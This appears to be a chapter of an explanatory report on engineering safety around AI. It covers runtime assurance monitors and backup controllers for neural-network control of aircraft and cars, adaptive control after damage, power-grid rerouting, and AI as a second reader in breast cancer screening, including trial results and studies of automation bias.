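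Maintenance planners also need to know how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose a planned replacement costs $20,000 and a failure in service costs $500,000. Mechanics can replace the bearing today or at a later visit, and visits are 100 hours apart. A bearing normally lasts 2,000 hours, so waiting for the next visit gets another $1,000 of use out of it, but a failure before then costs an extra $480,000. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of such a failure is below about 0.2%.

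If the forecast is 300 hours with a standard deviation of 50, the chance of failure in the next 100 hours is about 0.003%, assuming a normal distribution, so the planner should wait. At the next visit, the chance of failure before the following visit is about 2.3%, so the mechanics should replace the bearing then. If the standard deviation is 100 hours instead, the same average forecast gives a 2.3% chance of failure in the next 100 hours, and they should replace the bearing at once. For a safety-critical part, the operator would also set a maximum acceptable chance of failure, regardless of the savings from waiting.

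The decision depends on the small chance of an early failure, which is the hardest part of the forecast to check. By the 3/n rule, confirming that this chance is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 similar cases without a failure. A model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about early failures.

The US military has been trying to adopt predictive maintenance for more than 20 years. It spends $90 billion a year keeping its vehicles, ships and aircraft ready, mostly by servicing them on a schedule or repairing them after they break, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the Department of Defense had issued a policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, but that the services had made limited progress until recently. They had begun trials on some weapon systems, but did not regularly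 replace parts based on forecasts and had no firm plans for measuring the results.

Federal Times' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* claims more in its headline than this audit supports. The GAO expects predictive maintenance to prevent accidents and unnecessary work, but without measurements, nobody knows how many failures the military's forecasts have prevented. Army Technology reports that private companies often use predictive maintenance, which suggests they find it worthwhile, though they may value lower costs as much as greater safety.

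Success would be difficult to measure even with good records. When mechanics replace a part early, nobody finds out when it would have failed, so the most useful example for training the model is lost. Mechanics can recover some of this information by dismantling the removed parts and measuring the wear, or by running a few to failure on a test bench.

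## Backup controllers and recovery after a fault

When a controller goes wrong, another has to take over in time to prevent harm. Runtime assurance does this by monitoring an unproven controller during operation and switching to a trusted backup before safety is lost. It is a leading proposal for letting a neural network steer an aircraft, because it doesn't require proof that the network is always right. AI can also help with recovery, for example by learning to fly a damaged aircraft or to reroute power after a line fails.

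### How runtime assurance works

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9g in an F-16 over the Arizona desert. The jet dived from 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce run time assurance. A design similar to Auto GCAS, which protects against a human pilot's mistakes, could also protect against those of a neural network.

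The most common design, the simplex architecture, has four parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- The backup controller may do the job badly, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify that it keeps the system safe.
- The monitor checks whether the system is getting close to a state from which the backup could not recover.
- The switch passes on the advanced controller's commands until the monitor objects, and then the backup's.

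Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not how the advanced controller computes its commands. A company can therefore retrain a neural network used as the advanced controller without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues write that this approach should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller.

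Some systems correct a command instead of replacing the controller. If a neural network commands ten degrees of left turn and only six are safe, a filter can reduce the command to six. This is less abrupt than handing control to a backup, but the computer has to calculate the safe limit continuously.

### When the backup has to take over

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that the backup can keep acceptable. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but it cannot brake in time. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the system is still in the smaller, second set, and it has to allow for its own delay.

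Suppose a car travels at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d. The monitor and switch take t seconds to react, and the backup then brakes at a. The car covers vt before the brakes come on and v²/(2a) while stopping, so it stops in time only if

d > vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking. The switch must therefore come at 50 metres or earlier. Small changes in the conditions can move this point a long way:

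| Conditions | Latest distance for the switch |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 0.5 s delay, braking at 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| The delay is 1 s | 60 m |
| The advanced controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 57 m |
| The road is wet and the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s² | 90 m |
| The car is travelling at 30 m/s | 105 m |

The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay, which is not a safe assumption when the controller is untrusted. A conservative monitor instead bases its calculation on the worst command the controller could give before the next check.

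Measurement errors matter too. If a camera overestimates distances by 10%, the monitor reads 50 metres when the obstacle is about 45 metres away. The car then hits the obstacle at nearly 7 metres per second (24 kilometres per hour), even though the monitor, switch and brakes all worked as designed.

The backup controller must also be able to bring the system to a safe state. A car can stop, for example, while an aeroplane might circle in clear airspace. Engineers can work out in advance which states the backup can recover from, or the computer can repeatedly simulate the backup's manoeuvre during operation. Simulation works better for complicated systems and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

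### What NASA has proved

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a general rule for simplex systems with a proof assistant called PVS. The rule reduces the safety of the whole system to three claims:

1. The system starts in a safe state, with either the advanced controller allowed to run or the backup able to take over.
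2. Whatever the advanced controller does between two checks, the system stays safe, and if the next check fails, the backup can still recover.
3. From any state in which the backup takes over, it keeps the system safe.

The proof treats the advanced controller as a black box. For a drone, it may assume only a maximum speed, which holds whether the commands come from a neural network or are chosen at random.

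Slagel and colleagues applied the rule to three cases. In the first, a drone follows another without getting too close, and in the second, a drone moves sideways to avoid oncoming traffic. In the third, a fixed-wing drone flies freely inside a circle, and if it leaves, the backup turns it round and flies it back to the centre. The drone needs a strip of airspace around the circle in which to turn. It is enough for the strip to be as wide as the distance the drone can fly between two checks plus twice its turning radius. At 20 metres per second, with a check every half second and a turning radius of 50 metres, the width is 10 + 100 = 110 metres. Checking five times as often would save only 8 metres, so tightening the turn would help more.

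The proof of the rule for the drone that follows another also gave a maximum time between checks, which designers would have to respect. But these models are simple. The fixed-wing example ignores height, and a proof about equations of motion no longer applies if a gust or a damaged wing makes the real aircraft behave very differently from those equations. Slagel and colleagues say they did not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system.

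### How far a monitor can excuse an untrusted controller

The main aviation standard for this design is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It sets out an architecture for aircraft functions not built to traditional aerospace standards, and presents runtime assurance as an alternative to establishing safety during design.

NASA's *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) gives mostly similar advice but is stricter on this point, recommending that developers still carry out the usual safety work on the monitored function. The standard also warns against using a monitor to make up for a poor design, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as adequate evidence for a neural network.

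If a monitor misses one in 1,000 dangerous mistakes and the advanced controller makes one every 100 hours, a mistake gets past the monitor every 100,000 hours on average. If the controller makes one only every 10,000 hours, a mistake gets past every 10 million hours. This supports the stricter view, because a better controller improves the whole system by the same factor as a better monitor, provided that the two fail independently.

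Brat and Pai therefore recommend that conditions which disable the main function should not also disable the monitor or the backup. In the example with one mistake every 10,000 hours, suppose that a tenth of the mistakes happen when low sun blinds a camera that the controller and monitor share. The monitor misses all of these mistakes, and the combined failure rate rises from one failure in ten million hours to about one in 99,000.

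Under NASA's recommendations, engineers would also treat the monitor as a possible source of danger, since it can disconnect a controller that is working well. The Ariane 5 software did something similar when it shut down two healthy guidance units. Engineers would have to include such failures in the safety analysis and verify that the backup works from any state in which the monitor might activate it.

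### A neural network that taxis an aircraft

Collins Aerospace led one of the most detailed demonstrations, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and a controller steered using that estimate. According to Collins Aerospace, the team built the demonstration on Deep Taxi, a Boeing platform for autonomous taxiing.

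Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

- A GPS monitor tracks the aircraft's distance from the centre line and is the preferred source.
- A conventional vision program looks for the painted line. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS estimate.
- An inertial monitor calculates position from measured accelerations when neither of the others is available.
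- A confidence monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps the system decide when to resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

The inertial monitor is useful only for a short time. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration causes an error in the estimated position of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

The system uses the position estimate with the highest confidence and predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it slowed or stopped. It can then command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

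The team used a formal specification to generate the software that selects a monitor and chooses the speed, along with a proof that the software was correct. The proof covers only this small but important part of the system. It does not show that the GPS position is accurate or that the neural network can detect the line.

The engineers tested the complete design with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no number of runs, success rate or false-alarm rate, so the tests show that the design can work but not how reliably.

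The approach's main strength is that the monitors could detect the network's errors without identifying their cause. GPS can show that an aircraft is drifting off a taxiway whether the cause is afternoon shadows or a programming mistake. But this requires a separate way to measure what matters, in this case the aircraft's position. Without GPS, the neural network and the conventional vision program might both lose the line in fog.

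A system can switch to a second network before resorting to its conventional backup. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a 2024 NASA study by He and Schumann, tested this approach with two taxiing networks in the X-Plane flight simulator. One network had a small bias on one side of the centre line, and the other made larger errors far out on the opposite side. The monitor can select whichever network suits the current position, and it calls the conventional backup only if neither is good enough. This could avoid some unnecessary stops, but two networks with similar training may share weaknesses, as AI-written programs do. Each network also steered satisfactorily on its own in the simulator, because the controller tolerated its errors.

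Testing on real aircraft needs further layers of protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes plans for a neural network to fly one aircraft in formation with another. The testers would simulate every scenario first, and would test the collision-avoidance and boundary monitors with both a scripted controller and the network. If anything unexpected happened, the pilots of both aircraft would take control and end the test.

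### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Many hazards can't be checked with a measurement like a GPS position. A self-driving car has to detect pedestrians ahead, and the best available way to do so may be another neural network. Engineers can instead restrict a system to conditions it can handle, but then it needs to detect when it has left them. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. GPS can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but checking for fog takes computer vision, which also makes mistakes.

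Unfamiliar objects are a harder problem, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. The National Academies mention a system that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. A detector that relied on similar features might flag an unusual background but miss an unusual animal. If all the lorries in a network's training images were upright, the network may have no feature that indicates whether a lorry is lying on its side.

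Such a detector is also hard to test. Once engineers have collected examples of an unfamiliar object, they will usually want to train the network on them, which makes the object familiar. They can hold some examples back for testing, but the results are a good guide only if future surprises resemble those examples, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment. Tests on objects engineers already know about therefore cannot give a trustworthy estimate of how often the detector will miss ones they did not anticipate.

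Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) note that some unfamiliar images are harmless and that networks also make mistakes on familiar ones. Even the best model they cite for a standard set of photographs was right only about 91% of the time on images like those in its training data. They recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches. Several detectors that are good at spotting unfamiliar images do worse on that test.

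Comparing the network's output with data from a different kind of sensor is more promising. A laser scanner can detect a solid object where the network has classified the road as empty, although it can't distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign. A monitor can also check for impossible sequences, such as a pedestrian who appears in one video frame and disappears in the next.

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network for landing aircraft that locates features in camera images and produces well-calibrated estimates of its error, to within a fraction of a pixel. "Well-calibrated" means that features fall inside the network's 99% confidence regions about 99% of the time. A monitor could reject an image when the estimated error is too large for a safe landing. However,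 estimates that are well calibrated on one set of images may not be in weather missing from that set.

The network's uncertainty is useful even when it doesn't justify handing full control to the backup. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it should slow down and look again when it is closer. At 20 m/s the car in the braking example needs 50 metres to stop, but at 10 m/s it needs only 15, so slowing early gives the network more time before the backup has to act.

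### The cost of needless switching

Every handover to a backup controller carries some risk, so a cautious monitor can cause crashes through false alarms. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of these, so one gets through every million hours. Suppose the monitor also triggers a needless emergency stop every 100 hours, and one of these stops in 1,000 causes a crash because the car behind can't stop in time. False alarms then cause a crash every 100,000 hours, which is ten times as often as the monitor misses a dangerous mistake.

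The monitor still makes the car safer overall, with about one crash in 91,000 hours instead of one in 10,000. But if engineers make it more sensitive, so that it catches 99.9% of mistakes and raises a false alarm every hour, the emergency stops alone cause a crash every 1,000 hours, about ten times as often as the car would crash with no monitor.

Brat and Pai accept that a more critical function may justify more false alarms. That is reasonable if the backup action is nearly harmless, such as stopping a slow aircraft on an empty taxiway, but much less reasonable if it means stopping on a busy road.

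A system can also switch rapidly back and forth between controllers near the limit. Hobbs and colleagues note that this wears out machinery and makes the ride unpleasant. One remedy is to set different thresholds for switching to the backup and switching back. A car might hand over to the backup at 50 metres from an obstacle and return to the advanced controller only beyond 70 metres. In the NASA taxiing study, He and Schumann use rules to prevent repeated switching, and they blend the two controllers' commands during a change.

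### When there is no safe backup action

Some tasks have no simple, trusted alternative to a learned system. Ferreira and colleagues found that when a system depends on learned vision, the usual backup is either emergency braking or handing control to a person. Braking can be dangerous on a highway, and a person may take too long to work out what is happening. A driver who takes five seconds to respond at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres before responding.

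A drone making an emergency landing in a city must find a place with no people in it, and recognising people from the air takes a learned vision system. If the drone is landing because that system has failed, the backup controller can't use it. Designers could keep the drone within reach of landing sites checked in advance, but this restricts where it can fly.

Runtime assurance suits tasks where engineers can define danger using things they can measure independently, and where a simple action ends the danger. It works well for keeping an aircraft above the ground, which takes a terrain map, the aircraft's position and a pull-up manoeuvre, but it is a poor fit for driving through a crowded street. Ferreira and colleagues think that finding safe recovery actions for complex autonomous systems deserves much more attention, since most research goes no further than getting the monitor to raise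 an alarm.

### Learning to fly a damaged aircraft

Physical damage can also make a trusted backup unsafe. If the car's brakes lose half their force, it needs 90 metres to stop, so it will crash if the backup takes over at 50 metres. An aircraft with a jammed tail surface may respond to the controls in ways that its ordinary autopilot can't handle.

In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart. The debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up, and the crew lost the normal flight controls. In about 45 minutes, the pilots had to learn to steer by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

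An adaptive controller tries to do this kind of learning automatically. Suppose an aircraft normally rolls at 2 degrees per second for each degree that the controller moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings. For a roll of 10 degrees per second, the controller moves them 5 degrees. After damage, each degree produces only half as much roll, so the aircraft rolls at 5 degrees per second. The controller sees the shortfall and changes its estimate of the ailerons' effect. If it corrects half of the remaining error each time, the adjustment goes like this:

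| Step | Estimated roll per degree of aileron | Aileron movement | Actual roll rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the damage | 2.0 | 5.0° | 5.0° per second |
| First correction | 1.5 | 6.7° | 6.7° per second |
| Second correction | 1.25 | 8.0° | 8.0° per second |
| Third correction | 1.125 | 8.9° | 8.9° per second |

A neural network can make the same kind of correction when the effect also depends on speed, altitude and the other controls. But no controller can make the ailerons exceed their physical limits. If a faulty roll sensor reads half the true value, the controller will make the same corrections and roll a healthy aircraft twice as fast as the pilot wants. The system therefore has to distinguish sensor faults from damage before it adapts.

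NASA tested neural networks of this kind on a modified F-15 in the 2000s. Engineers simulated a jammed tail surface, and in other flights they altered the controls to make the aircraft less stable. They compared its behaviour with the network on and off. With the jammed surface, the network generally improved the pitch response, but with the network on, the pilot's corrections tended to set off a rolling oscillation. With the less stable aircraft, the network improved stability, but its settings kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred instead of converging. The pilots could always go back to conventional controls.

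Airliners still use control laws that engineers fixed in advance. Collins Aerospace explains that civil certification expects developers to specify and verify a system's behaviour completely before it operates, and a controller that keeps learning in flight has no fixed behaviour to verify. Runtime assurance, which uses a monitor to keep the aircraft in recoverable states, could limit what the controller does on a healthy aircraft. After serious damage, however, the monitor's criteria for a recoverable state may also be wrong, just when the adaptive controller is most needed.

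### Rerouting power after a line fails

Under the N-1 rule, a power grid with N components must keep working within its limits after losing any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. This resembles the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

Suppose three identical lines feed a city, each able to carry 100 megawatts, and the power divides equally between them. Together they could carry 300 megawatts, but if one then failed, the other two would have to carry 150 each. The operator must therefore keep the total at or below 200. If a line fails at 200, the remaining two are full, and losing another would overload the last. The grid still works but no longer meets the N-1 rule, so the operator has to bring in power by another route, start generators in the city or reduce demand before something else fails.

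The rule assumes that failures happen one at a time. In August 2003, several high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility had let grow too tall, and the lines failed within about an hour of each other. The utility's alarm software had also failed, so its operators did not realise how weak the grid had become. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

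Operators can often relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect at a substation, which reroutes power. This can be much cheaper than paying generators to change their output, but there are too many combinations to check. A substation that can attach each of ten lines to either of two conductors has 512 distinct arrangements, and ten such substations together have about 10²⁷.

A learning program can narrow down the possible changes. It trains on a simulated grid that loses lines at random, and it is rewarded for keeping the remaining lines within their limits. After a real failure, it could propose the 50 most promising changes, and a conventional calculation could test each one against the physics of the grid. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the operators have a checked list in five seconds. A bad proposal then mostly wastes computing time, provided that the calculation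 uses the grid's true condition. The program may still miss the best change, and the calculation can't detect that because it tests only the proposed changes.

France's transmission operator, RTE, has helped to run competitions for such programs, called Learning to Run a Power Network. One contest in 2020 included an opponent that disconnected lines while the programs tried to keep the grid running. The contests used simulated grids, so they don't show how a program would cope with wrong measurements, a switch that sticks or a storm that takes out several lines. In real use, many local distribution networks automatically isolate a damaged section and supply the customers beyond it from a neighbouring line, but these systems have mostly followed fixed rules and do not need a learned controller.

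## AI as a second check on human judgement

When a system has no automatic backup that engineers trust, the backup is usually a person. A person and an AI can also provide redundancy by doing the same task and checking each other's answers. But a person who knows the AI's conclusion may look less carefully, just as the guards in Sagan's example rely on one another to act. The safety of the pair therefore depends on what the person sees and when they see it.

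The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening, which already used redundancy. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Many countries are short of radiologists, so the people who run screening programmes want to know whether AI can take over some of the reading.

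### Four ways to combine a radiologist and an AI

- AI first: the radiologist sees the AI's score or marks before judging the image.
- Human first: the radiologist judges the image, then turns on the AI's marks and may change the verdict.
- Independent reading: neither sees the other's result, and other radiologists settle disagreements (arbitration).
- Triage: the AI's score determines whether one radiologist or two will read the image.

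Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 20% of cancers, and so does the AI. If they read the scans independently and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of cancers are missed by both. Exactly one of them flags another 32% (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and an arbitrator decides those cases. If arbitrators wrongly dismiss a quarter of them, the overall miss rate is 12%.

Suppose the radiologist sees the AI's marks from the start, and misses 5% of the cancers the AI marked and 50% of those it didn't. The overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 14%, which is still better than the radiologist alone. But if the clinic buys new X-ray machines and the AI starts to miss half of all cancers, a radiologist who trusts it as much as before will miss 27.5%, compared with 22.5% under independent reading.

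An AI can perform differently in a new clinic. Researchers who ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 British sites had to recalibrate its threshold because the images differed too much from earlier data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on triage comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. AI-supported reading worked as follows:

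1. An AI program, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but was told to turn on the AI's marks only after reading the image. Only scores of 8 and above came with marks.
4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for tests or referred the case to a meeting of two radiologists.

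The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others were hidden or grew afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the counts of readings, detected cancers and false alarms.

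| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

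The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading was therefore non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than the accepted margin, but the trial did not show that it was better. If the true difference is 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have a good chance of detecting it.

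The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, though part of it may come from finding cancers that would never have caused harm. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may still save lives, since many were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Reassuringly, the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

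### Where the second readers went

The trial added an AI check but removed most of the second human checks, so radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. That saved about 970 hours at the rate Lång and colleagues assume, 50 examinations an hour. Two radiologists read the examinations of the 3,800 women (7.2%) with an AI score of 10, and of another 368 whom the AI didn't score. The other 49,000 or so women had one radiologist instead of the usual two, unless that radiologist referred them to a meeting.

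The remaining second readings went to the women most likely to have cancer. In Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 women with a score of 10, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and one for every 5,000 with a score of 7 or below. If a second reader found one more cancer for every ten already found, it would take about 140 second readings to find an extra cancer among women with a score of 10, and about 50,000 among women with a score of 7 or below.

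In this arrangement, one mistake by the AI can weaken two checks that would otherwise be separate, which is known as a common-cause failure. If the AI gives a woman with cancer a low score, she loses her second reader, and her only reader sees a score suggesting that she is healthy.

MASAI can't show how many cancers the missing second readers would have found, because no group had both the AI and two radiologists for every woman. The trial also used a fairly weak form of human redundancy for comparison, because in this part of Sweden the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict. Two radiologists reading independently might have done better.

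The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for. If using AI had made them worse at reading without it, the control group's results would have been worse, making the AI look better than it was. There is little sign of this, since the control group's detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000 matched the programme's usual rate.

### Do radiologists and AI miss the same cancers?

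The AI does worse on the cancers radiologists miss than on the ones they find, so its misses are not independent of theirs. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

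We can roughly apply these shares to MASAI's control group. Out of 1,000 cancers, two radiologists find 738 and miss 262. About 95 of the cancers they find and 144 of those they miss don't get the AI's top score, or 239 in all. If the misses were independent, the radiologists and the AI would have about 63 misses in common. The estimated 144 is 2.3 times as high.

The overlap between the cancers that AI and radiologists miss is partly unavoidable, because some cancers don't show on the mammogram. In retrospective studies cited by Lång and colleagues, only 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. But an AI that gives its top score to 45% of the cancers radiologists missed could be a valuable second check if someone acts on the score.

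MRI can find some of the cancers that mammograms don't show. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI selected women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to have an MRI scan or not. The AI selected women for a test that could provide information another reader of the same mammogram could not.

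### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates without checking it properly. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to miss a problem because no alarm came.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced scored 82% and 46%, so even they were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The experiment may exaggerate the effect because no patients were at risk. It may also understate it, because radiologists might trust a system even more if it is rarely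 wrong.

Asking the radiologist to judge first does not fully solve the problem. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which readers detected significantly less when they merely expected AI support, and a study in which doctors moved their eyes less during bowel examinations with AI.

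MASAI's designers tried to use the bias. They expected a low score to make radiologists recall fewer healthy women and a high score to make them look harder. They took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that radiologists were not accepting the AI's alarms too readily. Radiologists also recalled only 39% of the women in the AI's highest-risk category (about 1% of the total), although they were told to recall all of them except obvious false alarms. But neither figure shows whether radiologists trusted low scores too much, because that mistake leads to missed cancers, which neither figure measures. The interval cancer results give some reassurance, though Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow if studies find the AI safe.

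Experiments with simulated cockpits found the same problem much earlier. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

Skitka and colleagues later found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid did not report. If two people each miss 41% of these events independently, both should miss only 17%, so watching the same aid seems to have removed most of the benefit of a second person. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no better at noticing unreported events. A second radiologist who sees the same AI score may therefore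 add less protection than one who doesn't.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

A human check also has to work when the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

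| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% was statistically significant and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

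However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which might have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

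The rate with the AI on was also below the rate before AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. This is another reason for caution, because a change in the patients or the workload would lower both later rates, whereas a loss of unaided skill should mainly affect examinations without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so most of the growths the doctors missed were probably less dangerous.

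A Japanese study found no such decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years and analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the hospital began using AI remained good without it, and the others did not get worse.

In a 2026 letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East pointed out that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers also averaged about two centimetres across, so a doctor would be unlikely to need AI to see them. The reply attributes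 the gap to other differences between the patients, which seems more likely than distraction, but the study can't rule distraction out.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced or switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying tended to do better. If the same is true of doctors, letting their attention drift while the AI works may harm their skills more than using AI does.

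### What an independent human check costs

A person's verdict is most independent when they record it before seeing any output from the AI and the AI does not affect how carefully they look. The table compares the cost of several arrangements, excluding the price of the AI.

| Arrangement | Can the AI's result affect the radiologist's first verdict? | Readings per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no AI | There is no AI | 2,000, plus meetings |
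| One radiologist who sees the AI's marks from the start | Yes | 1,000 |
| One radiologist, who then sees the AI's marks | No | 1,000, plus second looks |
| One radiologist and the AI, independently | No | 1,000, plus arbitration |
| Triage, as in MASAI | Yes | 1,155, including meetings |
| Two radiologists and the AI, all independently | No | 2,000, plus arbitration |

Having one radiologist and an AI read each case independently may take about as many radiologist readings as triage. If each flags 50 women in 1,000 and both flag ten of the same women, they disagree on 80 cases, which need arbitration. Having two radiologists review each of those cases adds 160 readings to the original 1,000, for a total of 1,160.

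Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested this approach. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the study's radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that a high AI score sent a case to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI performed about as well as two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Since the costs look similar, independent reading seems the better choice for a clinic worried about automation bias, although MASAI's randomised results are stronger evidence that triage works. The consensus meeting remains a weak point because its members may defer to the AI or dismiss it too easily.

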